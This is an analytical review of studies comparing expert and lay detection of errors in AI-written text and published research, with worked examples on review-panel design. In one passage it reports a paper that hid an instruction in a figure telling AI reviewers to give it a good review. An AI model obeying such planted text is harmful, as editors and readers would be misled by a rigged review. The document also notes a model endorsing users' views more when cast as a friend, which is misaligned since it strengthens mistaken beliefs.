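Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, describes a study by Zixiu Wu, Simone Balloccu and colleagues in which therapists and lay people rated "reflections", where a therapist restates what a client has said. Real therapists wrote some of the reflections, and GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now very old models, generated the others. The correlation between lay people's and therapists' ratings of acceptability was 0.74 for GPT-2 but only 0.44 for GPT-3.

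Reiter concludes that experts become more necessary as models improve, because the remaining problems are subtler or because fluent writing misleads lay readers. Either explanation is plausible, but the correlation could also have fallen for other reasons. If GPT-3 wrote fewer garbled replies, which almost anyone can recognize, the raters had fewer easy cases to agree on, so the correlation could have fallen even if their judgment was as good as before. It would also fall in the same way if therapists overlooked problems that lay people noticed.

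Both experts and lay people also rated the real therapists' reflections lower when they were mixed with GPT-3's than with GPT-2's, and the drop was considerably larger for lay people. Whether a lay reader flags a sentence may therefore depend on what else is in the batch.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which replied to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. The researchers asked whether each reply soothed the writer, reframed the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorsed the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame. Endorsement can be appropriate, but it can also strengthen a mistaken belief, such as that a friend who forgot to call was being spiteful.

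Two clinically trained raters from a university counseling program labeled 60 replies. Ninety-four lay people rated a larger set that included those 60, with about three people per reply. The table compares the lay majority's ratings with the trained raters' labels where the two trained raters agreed.

| Behavior | Lay majority saw it when both trained raters did | Lay majority saw it when neither trained rater did | d′ calculated from these rates |
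|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 1.3 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 1.3 |

Chi and colleagues emphasize that lay people detected only 60% of the endorsements (18 of 30, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). But d′ was about the same for all three behaviors, so the lay majority could tell whether a reply endorsed the writer's view about as well as whether it was soothing. It was just more reluctant to label a reply an endorsement. Individual lay raters agreed with each other least about endorsement, so it may still have been the hardest behavior for one person to judge.

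Lay people's overall ratings were much less informative. They rated replies about equally helpful whether the model was told to act as a friend or as a therapist, although the friend version agreed with the writer's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often in the full set of replies. A company that only asks users whether an answer was helpful may therefore miss things that the same users could have pointed out if asked directly.

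The lay majority missed 12 endorsements that both trained raters had marked. It also marked some that neither trained rater had marked, at most 21 judging by the false-alarm rate. Most of these may well have been mistakes, since the trained raters probably understood the definitions better, but the study counted them all as mistakes without rechecking them.

### How stable expert labels are

Expert ratings used as an answer key should not depend on which expert gave them. In Chi and colleagues' study, agreement between the two trained raters was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average lay rating of endorsement matched the average expert rating about as well (0.41), although averaging across people removes some individual errors and so raises this figure.

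In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 replies that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about mental health problems. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum. They disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm.

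The psychiatrists differed consistently, so adding more raters would not solve this problem. Their average scores were up to 1.69 points apart on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. If a lay reader objects that a reply to a suicidal person is too pushy, one psychiatrist might agree and another might not, so comparing the objection with their average score would not settle whether the reply is flawed.

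Experts agree more about things they can point to in the text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts judge 200 conversations in which people, not AI systems, offered support. Agreement was 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave, but 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Expert ratings are a more trustworthy answer key for the first kind of question, but even there, experts may agree because they all overlooked the same thing.

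### Crowd workers and bad summaries

Lay raters may also do poorly because they are careless rather than because they lack knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well crowd workers and language models find bad summaries of news articles, using summaries from systems that are now at least five years old. Three people who had developed summarization systems and written papers about them had rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or below as bad.

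The false-alarm rates below follow from the share of good summaries that each group accepted.

| What raters judged | Summaries the developers rated bad | Crowd hits | Crowd false alarms | GPT-4 hits | GPT-4 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 41% | 22% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 17% | 22% | 71% | 4% |
| Fluency | 7% | 30% | 23% | 43% | 3% |
| Relevance | 21% | 17% | 14% | 69% | 24% |

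The crowd workers performed near chance, with a d′ between −0.2 and 0.2 for every quality. They flagged consistent summaries slightly more often than inconsistent ones. A different standard for giving a 3 or a 4 would not explain such a low d′.

This failure is striking because the task required little expertise. The raters had the article, and anyone who compared it with the summary had a fair chance of noticing a statement that did not match. Some of these raters were probably not reading closely.

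*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this interpretation by separating crowd workers from non-experts who worked attentively. On texts that language models labeled alike, subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time. Attentive non-experts had similarly high agreement, while crowd workers agreed much less. On texts that the models labeled differently, agreement fell to 60% among experts and fell similarly among attentive non-experts. Studies that use only crowd workers may therefore be weak evidence of what careful non-experts can do.

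Li and colleagues found that the developers had also made mistakes, accepting as fluent some summaries with spelling errors that the models correctly flagged. The experts had missed a flaw in the text itself, but so had the crowd workers in the case the paper describes in detail. The researchers also looked for cases where crowd workers were right and the models wrong, and found few. But they counted crowd workers as right only when they agreed with the developers, so this search could not find an error that only the crowd had noticed.

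Language models are not an obvious substitute for either group. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets. When the ratings used a scale, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that models and non-experts both rely on superficial features. But the experts and non-experts had mostly rated different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain the gap. In the studies by Chi and colleagues and Li and colleagues, where everyone judged the same texts, models were generally closer to the experts than lay raters were.

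### What experts and lay users look for

People may also disagree about a text because they are looking for different things. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and people who had used a dietitian or tutor wrote criteria for judging AI answers. They wrote some criteria after reading only the user's question, then revised them after seeing answers from three AI systems.

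For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the AI to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and protein. A lay user asked only for high-fiber foods. Three of the five dietitians wanted the AI to ask a person who hoped to lose weight about their goals before giving advice. Lay users asked more often for short answers, headings, plain-language summaries and reasons for the advice, and one wanted price comparisons.

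The split between teachers and lay users was less clear in mathematics. The teachers wanted correct terminology, but also reasons, such as why a solution adds two speeds together. Lay users asked for diagrams, which no teacher mentioned, and put more emphasis on telling students where they had gone wrong. One lay user wanted the AI to use the time it had just calculated to find the distance. A reader can check for an unfinished solution like this from the question and the answer alone.

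Szymanski and colleagues reported what experts and lay users said a good answer should contain, but did not count how many errors each group found. A person who asks for accuracy won't necessarily notice a false number. The study shows what experts and lay users say they would pay attention to, which is a reason to expect them to catch different errors but not evidence that they do.

### Unclear text and personal taste

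A lay user's complaint about wording may identify a communication flaw or only express a preference, depending on whether the wording affects what readers understand. For example, a request for plain language identifies a flaw if many patients misunderstand the original, while a request for bullet points is a preference if people understand the paragraph just as well without them.

Lay people's complaints deserve more weight here than their approval. If a patient says she can't follow a sentence, at least one intended reader can't, but a patient who says it is clear may have misunderstood it. Asking lay readers whether a text is clear will therefore find confusing passages more reliably than misleading ones.

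Researchers could test whether a lay reader's objection reflects a real flaw or only a preference. They would give one group of readers the original text and another group a version revised to meet the objection, then ask both groups what it means. If the second group understands more, the lay reader found a real flaw. Gotlieb and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared two ways to report a blood culture, although they did not start from a lay reader's objection.

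Experts also object to wording. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, eight of the ten scientists complained without prompting that answers to questions about their papers were wordy or repetitive. Some wanted full technical detail, while others found the same amount excessive, which looks more like a difference in taste than a flaw in the answers. Several also worried that plausible but false statements would mislead readers outside their field, though the curse of knowledge may make it hard for experts to predict how such readers will respond.

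### Scientists and a model developer

Martin-Boyle and colleagues use the answer about testing a microphone array as an example of what scientists see and a model developer misses. They say the scientist recognized an error in the order of the tests, while the developer noted only missing information.

The example is weaker than it sounds. The scientist called the answer accurate but incomplete, and did not say that it put any tests in the wrong order. In their final list of error types, Martin-Boyle and colleagues distinguish a missing event from events in the wrong order, and class the first as an omission. The developer had also noted the omission, but the developer's labels did not show that it mattered because the missing test came first and shaped what followed.

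In their other labels, the developer also focused more on how the model extracted information and handled different formats, while the scientists focused more on scholarly quality. The scientists used the label "misleading", which the team later dropped because many kinds of error can mislead. The developer's labels would be more useful for repairing the system, and the scientists' for deciding whether to rely on an answer.

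The study contains a little evidence on internal flaws. Five of the ten scientists pointed out a contradiction within an answer on their first reading, and none pointed out any more when rereading with a list of questions. But each scientist read different answers, and nobody independently counted the contradictions in them, so these numbers don't show what share of the contradictions the scientists caught.

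### Familiarity with AI as a separate skill

Frequent users of AI may notice things that domain experts and other lay people miss. In Russell and colleagues' study, five frequent users voted on whether a person or an AI system had written each of 300 articles, and the majority was wrong about only one. They did not all rely on the same clues. Only one user noticed that the names Emily and Sarah kept appearing in the AI articles. At least one of the two names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Other users paid attention to grammar, the flow of the article or how natural the quotations sounded.

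People who seldom used AI for writing looked at some of the same features as frequent users but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words the models overused. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true. Yet they were nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

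A sentence that calls a bridge "a testament to human ingenuity" may sound like AI even if its facts about the bridge are correct. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, and their participants seldom used it as a clue to whether AI wrote a text. Someone checking AI output already knows that AI wrote it, so they learn nothing new by identifying the author.

Skill at spotting AI writing would help a checker find errors only if the signs of AI writing were also signs of error. Quotations are the most likely to be both. The frequent users mentioned them in 22% of their explanations, sometimes because everyone quoted in an article sounded alike. A reader who therefore suspects that a quotation is invented has good reason to look it up, even without knowing the subject.

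Knowing how AI systems typically fail could be more useful than knowing how they write. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, only one scientist noticed invented citation details without prompting, because the AI had got the scientist's own name wrong. The researchers suspect that the others did not know how often language models invent references, and that checking references took too much effort. A non-expert who knew how often this happens might have checked the references first. This is one of the more plausible ways a non-expert could outperform a specialist, but the study did not test it because it included no non-experts.

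Users' own accounts suggest that knowing the subject and noticing odd or poor output both help people catch errors. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people said they could usually tell when ChatGPT was wrong about a familiar subject, though one relied on odd phrasing. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered false output from a language model, and more than half of those said they recognized it mainly by its poor quality. But people can only describe the errors they noticed, and they are most likely to have believed polished false statements about unfamiliar subjects.

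### Finding out who was right

Besides planting flaws, researchers could collect the passages that only lay readers flagged and check whether each objection is correct. No published study seems to have done this for AI-written text, but a few have rechecked disagreements between people and models.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 46 arguments about the minimum wage on which GPT-4o, o3-mini or both disagreed with human labels. Of GPT-4o's 31 supposed errors, 13 were mistakes by the human annotators, as were 10 of o3-mini's 35. If even half that share of lay readers' supposed false alarms were real catches, studies that score lay readers against an expert key would noticeably understate what they find, but nobody knows whether the share is that high.

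*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) comes closest to testing individual flags, though it did not compare experts with lay people. In the study, people and models highlighted problems in texts. The researchers judged 45% of a sample of 108 human flags to be correct, about the same share as for the models. The models' correct flags overlapped little with the human flags (24% by a strict measure and 51% by a looser one). If the human flags had been used as the answer key, many of the models' correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

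Adjudicators should not know who raised an objection, because they may side with the specialist. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts reviewed 101 texts on which a model's label differed from the original human label, without knowing which label came from the model. They chose the two about equally often. One expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases, while the other two did so in 5% and 9%. Adjudication can thus fail to produce an answer when the categories are vague.

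Researchers could also show the lay objection to the original expert and ask for a second verdict. This takes little effort, but the answer is hard to interpret. Most of the mathematicians who had accepted a disputed calculus proof still accepted it after reading an objection, and they may have been stubborn or right. Other experts may give in to any objection that seems reasonable. To account for this, researchers could mix the lay readers' objections with made-up objections to correct passages. If experts accept the lay readers' objections more often than the made-up ones, the lay readers have probably found real errors.

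Internal flaws are the easiest place to start because they are often much easier to confirm than to notice. Once an accountant has pointed out that 3 and 8 do not make 12, other readers can confirm the error without asking an oncologist.

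## Errors that reviewers missed in published work

Scientific journals usually ask domain experts to review a paper before publishing it, but some errors get through and readers find them later. Published research can therefore supply confirmed errors that experts had a chance to catch, which most comparisons of AI-written text lack.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

The medical journal BMJ has tested its own reviewers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Whether reviewers knew who had written the paper or had to sign their reports made no difference to the number they found.

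*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial with 607 reviewers. The researchers sent each reviewer three papers, one after another, and every paper contained nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others received a self-study package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), an earlier paper on the same trial, gives these results:

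| Training | Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | Major errors found in third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| None | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error in the second paper. By the third paper, about six months later, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Smith (2006) suggests in *Peer review* that training might work better on newer reviewers, since most reviewers in the trial had been reviewing for a long time.

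Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. All three papers deserved rejection, so the trial can't show whether training made people better at recognizing errors or just more critical. Neither BMJ experiment measured false alarms.

Reviewers may also have seen more errors than they reported. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who reviewed a paper with eight planted errors for the BMJ, recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to send more if the editors wanted them, but they never asked. Stopping early probably doesn't explain most of the misses, though. In the larger trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, even though they had less reason to stop after a few fatal flaws.

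The planted errors in the larger trial concerned research methods, and the researchers chose topics relevant to all areas of health care. Reviewers most often reported a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. A statistician with no medical training might well have noticed this error. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews, but neither experiment included people from outside medicine.

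### Contradictions in a published trial

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) tested how well 260 people with different amounts of experience could find discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published report on a stem cell treatment for heart failure. The report contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not all be true. It had passed peer review and, after critics complained, a second statistical review.

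Many of the discrepancies took only arithmetic to find. According to the report, 18.1% of 200 patients had a certain lesion, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. Elsewhere, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

Although the researchers had told readers to look for discrepancies, the readers missed 95.3% of them, and 62% found none. Half of the readers were medical students. The others, mostly doctors and scientists, did slightly better, but the median reader in both groups found none. Readers who had published more papers also tended to find slightly more discrepancies (a correlation of 0.13).

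So experience helped a little even with flaws that took no medical knowledge to spot, and novices showed no advantage. But the novices were medical students, not lay people, and Cole and colleagues did not report false alarms. Individual readers also differed much more than the groups did, and one found 26 of the 39 discrepancies.

Readers' goals may have mattered more than their experience. Only 30% said they had looked for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Many had instead compared the treatments or thought about the conclusions, as people normally do when they read a trial report.

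People dedicated to finding errors can do much better. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each examined 100 trial reports, and the team confirmed 479 discrepancies. The published counts imply that each scientist found about 46% of them on average. They spent a median of 23 minutes on a report, compared with 20 minutes for Cole and colleagues' readers. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because nobody knows how many discrepancies the whole team missed, but the gap is very large.

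Of the discrepancies, 62% were noticed by only one of the three scientists. An outsider may therefore find an error in a published paper simply because they are one more reader.

### A student and the "critical positivity ratio"

In 2005, the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the consultant Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish if they have between 2.9013 and 11.6346 positive emotions for every negative one. Their paper appeared in *American Psychologist*, a leading journal, and other scholars had cited it 322 times by April 2013.

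In 2011, in a part-time master's course in positive psychology, Nick Brown came across the claim that a universal constant could predict whether people would flourish. He had spent most of his career running computer networks. According to The Week's *This is what happens when you blow a celebrated theory wide open*, he doubted the claim. He mentioned it to a classmate with a background in natural science, who only shrugged.

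The first doubt about the ratio required no advanced mathematics. Fredrickson and Losada applied the same ratio to individuals, couples and groups of any size. *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (Brown, Sokal and Friedman, 2013) points out that no other aspect of human behavior is known to be constant to five significant digits.

Showing why the number was wrong took more knowledge. Losada had borrowed the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of how heat moves a fluid, and used them to describe emotions. Such equations apply only if the quantities change smoothly, at rates that depend solely on their current values. A researcher has to show that these conditions hold and justify the particular equations and constants. Brown and colleagues found that Losada had done almost none of this.

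The ratio of 2.9013 was supposed to mark the point where the equations switch from repetitive to chaotic behavior. In the fluid model, steady flow becomes unstable when r, which roughly measures how strongly heat drives the flow, reaches

r = σ(σ + b + 3) / (σ − b − 1)

Here σ and b are properties of the fluid and its flow. With the usual values of 10 and 8/3, the critical r is about 24.7; with b at 2, it would be about 21.4. The usual values come from a 1962 paper on fluids, whose author chose them as an illustration. A threshold calculated from them is not evidence about people unless somebody shows that emotions follow the same equations with the same constants.

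Brown and colleagues say that most psychologists are unlikely to be experts in differential equations, and that the papers explained the mathematics only vaguely. The psychologists who read the paper were therefore mostly non-experts in the part that was wrong.

Brown knew more mathematics than some accounts suggest. Science News' *Ratio for a good life exposed as 'nonsense'* describes him as having little mathematical education beyond high school, but The Week reports that he has a Cambridge degree in computer science. *Physics envy in psychology* (2015), a lecture by his coauthor Alan Sokal, reproduces parts of Brown's first email to Sokal. In it, Brown presented himself as a mathematical novice, then gave two pages of detailed mathematical criticism.

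He also had help from Sokal, a physicist and mathematician, and Harris Friedman, a psychologist. Their critique led to a partial retraction of the 2005 paper, according to Mind Hacks' *The death of the chaotic positivity ratio* (2013).

Brown has since found problems in other papers. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes how he discovered an instruction for any AI system reviewing a paper to give it a good review, hidden in a figure in tiny letters the same color as the graph. He had been searching papers for such instructions, and by then he was an experienced checker, whatever the paper's subject.

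### A missing zero

In 2024, researchers reported in the journal *Chemosphere* finding flame retardants and other toxic chemicals in 85% of 203 black plastic items, including kitchen utensils. They estimated that a person could take in 34,700 nanograms of one flame retardant a day from utensils, and compared this with a safety limit from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

The limit is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or 420,000 nanograms for a 60-kilogram adult. The paper gave it as 42,000, according to a *National Post* article quoted by FlowingData (2024). The estimated exposure was therefore about 8% of the limit, not 83%.

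This is an internal flaw, and anyone who can multiply can confirm it. Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, noticed it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). He was not one of the study's reviewers, but he is a chemist (RNZ, 2024), so he was not a layman. His knowledge of chemicals may have made the result look suspicious, or he may just have checked the multiplication.

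Specialists also find slips of this kind in their own field. In 2026, a psychology journal published a study of how AI use affects people's confidence at work. Retraction Watch reports that Sandra Grinschgl, who studies how people hand mental tasks over to technology, noticed that the bars in one chart did not match their labels. She and two colleagues then raised further concerns, and the journal retracted the paper after its author refused to share the data with the editors. Any reader could have seen the mismatched bars, but the first person to report problems was a specialist who was puzzled by the description of how the data were collected.

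### Errors in AI-written work

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The next day, it withdrew three. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

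Public accounts don't seem to identify who noticed the sign error or what training they had, so the catch can't be credited to either experts or non-experts. A sign error is an internal flaw, but few people without mathematical training could follow research mathematics well enough to find one.

Invented references are easier for a non-expert to check. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, when AI writing tools were spreading, although the timing alone doesn't prove that AI wrote any particular reference.

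These fabricated references got past the papers' authors and into print. A person can find them by searching, without knowing the subject, and Topaz's team did so with the help of AI. But only one paper in 277 had a fabricated reference, so a person checking by hand would have to go through many papers to find one.

Editors can make the same mistake. In May 2026, three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial with 31 references. At least nine did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted the editorial in November, after the editors' explanations did not resolve the problem. It has not been established whether the editors used AI.

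### What the finders knew

None of the people named above was an ordinary layperson. Brown had a background in computing and was studying psychology, Schwarcz was a chemist, and Grinschgl worked on the paper's own topic. Sokal was an outsider to psychology but an expert in the mathematics that the psychologists had misused.

Papers often draw on several fields, and a reviewer chosen for knowing the main subject may be a novice in the methods, as happened with the positivity ratio. That case supports asking a mathematician to check the mathematics in a psychology paper, but it doesn't show that a person without relevant skills would have helped.

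The statistician Gelman (2014) doubts that many psychologists believed the positivity ratio, and thinks they found it easier to leave the claim alone than to confront it. In his view, Brown and colleagues stood out less for noticing the problem than for making the effort to publish a critique in a prominent journal. Gelman offers this as an impression, and judging by the 322 citations, plenty of scholars were at least willing to repeat the claim. But if he is partly right, some of the specialists who seem to have missed the error had seen it and said nothing.

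### Which cases get reported

A part-time student who overturns a famous theory makes a better story than a professor who corrects a colleague, so press coverage can make outsiders' catches seem more common, and the outsiders less qualified, than they are. The Week calls Brown a "plucky amateur", and a British newspaper's headline said he was taking on America's "academic establishment". Gelman objected to the headline because most of the establishment had never heard of the positivity ratio.

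False accusations attract much less attention. An outsider who sends a mistaken complaint to an editor will usually get a polite refusal, and no one will write about it. In one case that was reported, an anonymous person alleged that a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, contained invented references and other signs of AI use. Dignum said she had made ordinary editing mistakes, and the national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case. The dismissal doesn't mean that every reference was correct, and nobody has said whether the accuser was an outsider.

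No one knows how many outsiders also read these papers and noticed nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 specialists and 200,000 outsiders read about a study, and that 1 in 100 specialists but only 1 in 10,000 outsiders would notice its error. On average, 5 specialists and 20 outsiders would notice it, so most of the finders would be outsiders even though each specialist was 100 times as likely to find it. Widely publicized studies, such as the one on black plastic, attract many readers from outside the field.

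Cole and colleagues avoided this problem by counting both the readers who found flaws and those who found none. Their finding that less experienced readers did slightly worse is therefore better evidence about who catches internal flaws than any of the individual cases.

Some valid criticisms also go unpublished. In his first email to Sokal, Brown doubted that anyone would publish his. According to a comment under Gelman's post, evidently by Brown, *American Psychologist* first rejected the critique for arriving seven years late and accepted it only after Brown and his coauthors appealed. Gelman writes that a sociology journal rejected one of his own criticisms for lack of space, without disputing that it was correct. If a well-known statistician has trouble publishing a correction, outsiders without his reputation or a coauthor like Sokal have probably found errors that were never publicly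 reported.

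## Whether adding non-experts to a review panel catches more errors

Some errors in published papers were found mainly because one more person read them. An organization that checks AI answers can also add a reader, but it has to choose between another domain expert and a non-expert. The better choice depends largely on whether experts tend to miss the same errors and on how much trouble a false alarm causes.

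### A second expert or a non-expert

The earlier invented example had 200 AI explanations, 20 of them flawed. The expert caught 16 flaws, missed 4, and flagged 9 of the 180 sound explanations. Suppose the organization adds a second expert who has the same training and the same overall rates of catching flaws and flagging sound explanations. Because both experts learned to look for the same things, the second catches only 20% of the flaws that the first missed. Their misses are correlated, meaning that when one expert misses a flaw, the other is more likely than usual to miss it too.

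The organization could instead add the non-expert, who flags 40% of flawed explanations and 25% of sound ones, independently of the first expert.

| | Second expert, correlated misses | Second expert, independent misses | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught among the first expert's 4 misses | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| New false alarms among the 171 sound items the first expert passed | 8.6 | 8.6 | 42.8 |
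| New false alarms per extra catch | 10.7 | 2.7 | 26.7 |

If the experts' misses are correlated, the non-expert catches twice as many of the missed flaws as the second expert, but adds about 43 false alarms instead of 9. The non-expert is the better addition only if the extra catches save more than the extra false alarms cost. The break-even point is

cost of a missed flaw / cost of a false alarm = (42.75 − 8.55) / (1.6 − 0.8) ≈ 43

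The non-expert also adds about 43 false alarms, but the matching number is a coincidence. If an expert needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, missing a flaw would have to be as bad as losing three and a half hours of the expert's time. A wrong drug in a letter to a patient could easily be that bad, but a clumsy sentence in a product description probably wouldn't be. If a missed flaw does less harm than about 11 false alarms, neither reader is worth adding, even for free.

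If the experts' misses are independent, the second expert catches 3.2 of the four flaws and still adds only 9 false alarms. This is better than the non-expert on both counts, so the non-expert is the worse choice however missed flaws are weighed against false alarms. Even partial independence can remove the non-expert's advantage. If the second expert catches 30% of the first expert's misses, the break-even ratio doubles to about 86, and at 40% or more the non-expert is never the better addition.

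The break-even ratio also depends on how common flaws are. In the example, one in ten explanations is flawed. If the other rates stayed the same, the ratio would be about 5 with flaws in half of the explanations and about 470 with flaws in one in a hundred. Non-experts are therefore easier to justify for checking a weak AI system, or a batch someone already suspects, than a system that is nearly always right.

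Most of the non-expert's disadvantage comes from false alarms, which a narrower job might reduce. Suppose the organization tells the non-expert to flag only sums that don't add up and statements that contradict each other, and this lowers the share of sound items flagged from 25% to 5%. If the non-expert still caught 30% of the expert's misses, that would be 1.2 flaws caught with 9 false alarms, the same number of false alarms as a second expert would raise. The non-expert would then be a better addition than a second expert with correlated misses, however missed flaws are weighed against false alarms. These rates are also invented, but they show why the instructions may matter as much as the choice of reader.

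### When reviewers miss the same flaws

If reviewers miss flaws independently, the chance that at least one of them flags a given flaw is

1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

where h₁ to hₙ are their hit rates. Without independence, the formula becomes

1 − m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Here m₁ is the chance that the first reviewer misses the flaw, and each later term (m₂, m₃ and so on) is the chance that the next reviewer misses a flaw that all earlier reviewers missed. Two experts with independent misses catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96% of flaws. With the correlated misses in the example, they catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 84%. The expert and the non-expert together catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%. Replacing hit rates with false-alarm rates in the same formulas gives the chance of at least one false alarm on a sound item.

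Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some flaws are harder to see than others. The example's numbers fit exactly if every expert catches the 15 most obvious of the 20 flaws and has only a 20% chance of catching each of the other five. Each additional expert would then catch 20% of the flaws the previous ones had missed. Four experts would leave 2.0 flaws and raise 33 false alarms, while one expert and one non-expert would leave 2.4 flaws and raise 52 false alarms. So more experts can make up for correlated misses, but only if the organization can pay for them and each one has some chance of seeing the flaw. Adding oncologists won't help if no oncologist notices that "your nodes are positive" confuses patients.

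The overlap between real experts' misses varies. In the Florence mammography study, radiologists caught 22% of the faint cancers their colleagues had missed, close to the 20% assumed here, but 50% of the clearly visible ones. The three scientists who checked clinical trial reports also found mostly different discrepancies from one another. People with similar training can therefore catch many errors that their colleagues miss, particularly when the errors are easy to see and were simply overlooked.

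Agreement between experts is also less reassuring when they tend to miss the same errors. If two experts pass an explanation and their misses are independent, the chance that it is flawed is about 1 in 200. With the correlated misses in the example, the chance is 1 in 52. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both relied on the same X-ray.

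In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists' diagnoses improved on average when they saw the patient's clinical history, but not when they saw the AI's predictions. This suggests an extra reviewer is more useful if they know something the others don't, though the researchers varied what each radiologist saw, not who sat on a panel.

### Three ways to combine the flags

A panel also needs a rule for turning its members' flags into a decision. The simplest is to count an explanation as flawed if anyone flags it. Another is majority vote. A third is to count experts' flags directly but require non-experts to give written reasons for theirs. An expert must answer those reasons, and a non-expert's flag counts only if the expert accepts the reasons.

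The table applies these rules to a panel of two experts and one non-expert, using the 15 plain flaws and five hard ones described above. It assumes that all false alarms are independent. For the written reasons, it also assumes that an expert accepts 75% of the non-expert's correct objections and 10% of the mistaken ones.

| Panel and rule | Flaws caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
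| One expert | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| Two experts, any flag counts | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Two experts and a non-expert, any flag counts | 18.1 | 58.2 |
| Two experts and a non-expert, majority vote | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Two experts and a non-expert, expert answers the non-expert's reasons | 17.8 | 21.6 |

With a majority vote, the three reviewers catch slightly fewer flaws than one expert alone. The vote discards every flaw that only one reviewer flagged. A majority vote is a good way to reduce false alarms, but it defeats the purpose of adding a non-expert to find what experts miss.

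Requiring written reasons looks like a good compromise. Compared with two experts alone, it adds about four false alarms per extra catch, while counting every non-expert flag adds about 32. However, an expert has to answer about 42 objections, or one for every five explanations, to gain one more catch. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that experts accept 75% of correct objections. If they accept only a quarter, the panel catches 17.1 flaws, and adding the non-expert is hardly worth the effort. The case of the mathematicians who stood by a disputed calculus proof suggests that a low acceptance rate is quite possible.

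Majority voting owes much of its reputation to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) lists its conditions: voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than any one voter, and larger groups do better still. The non-expert in the example doesn't meet these conditions on flawed explanations, because they judge only 40% of them correctly.

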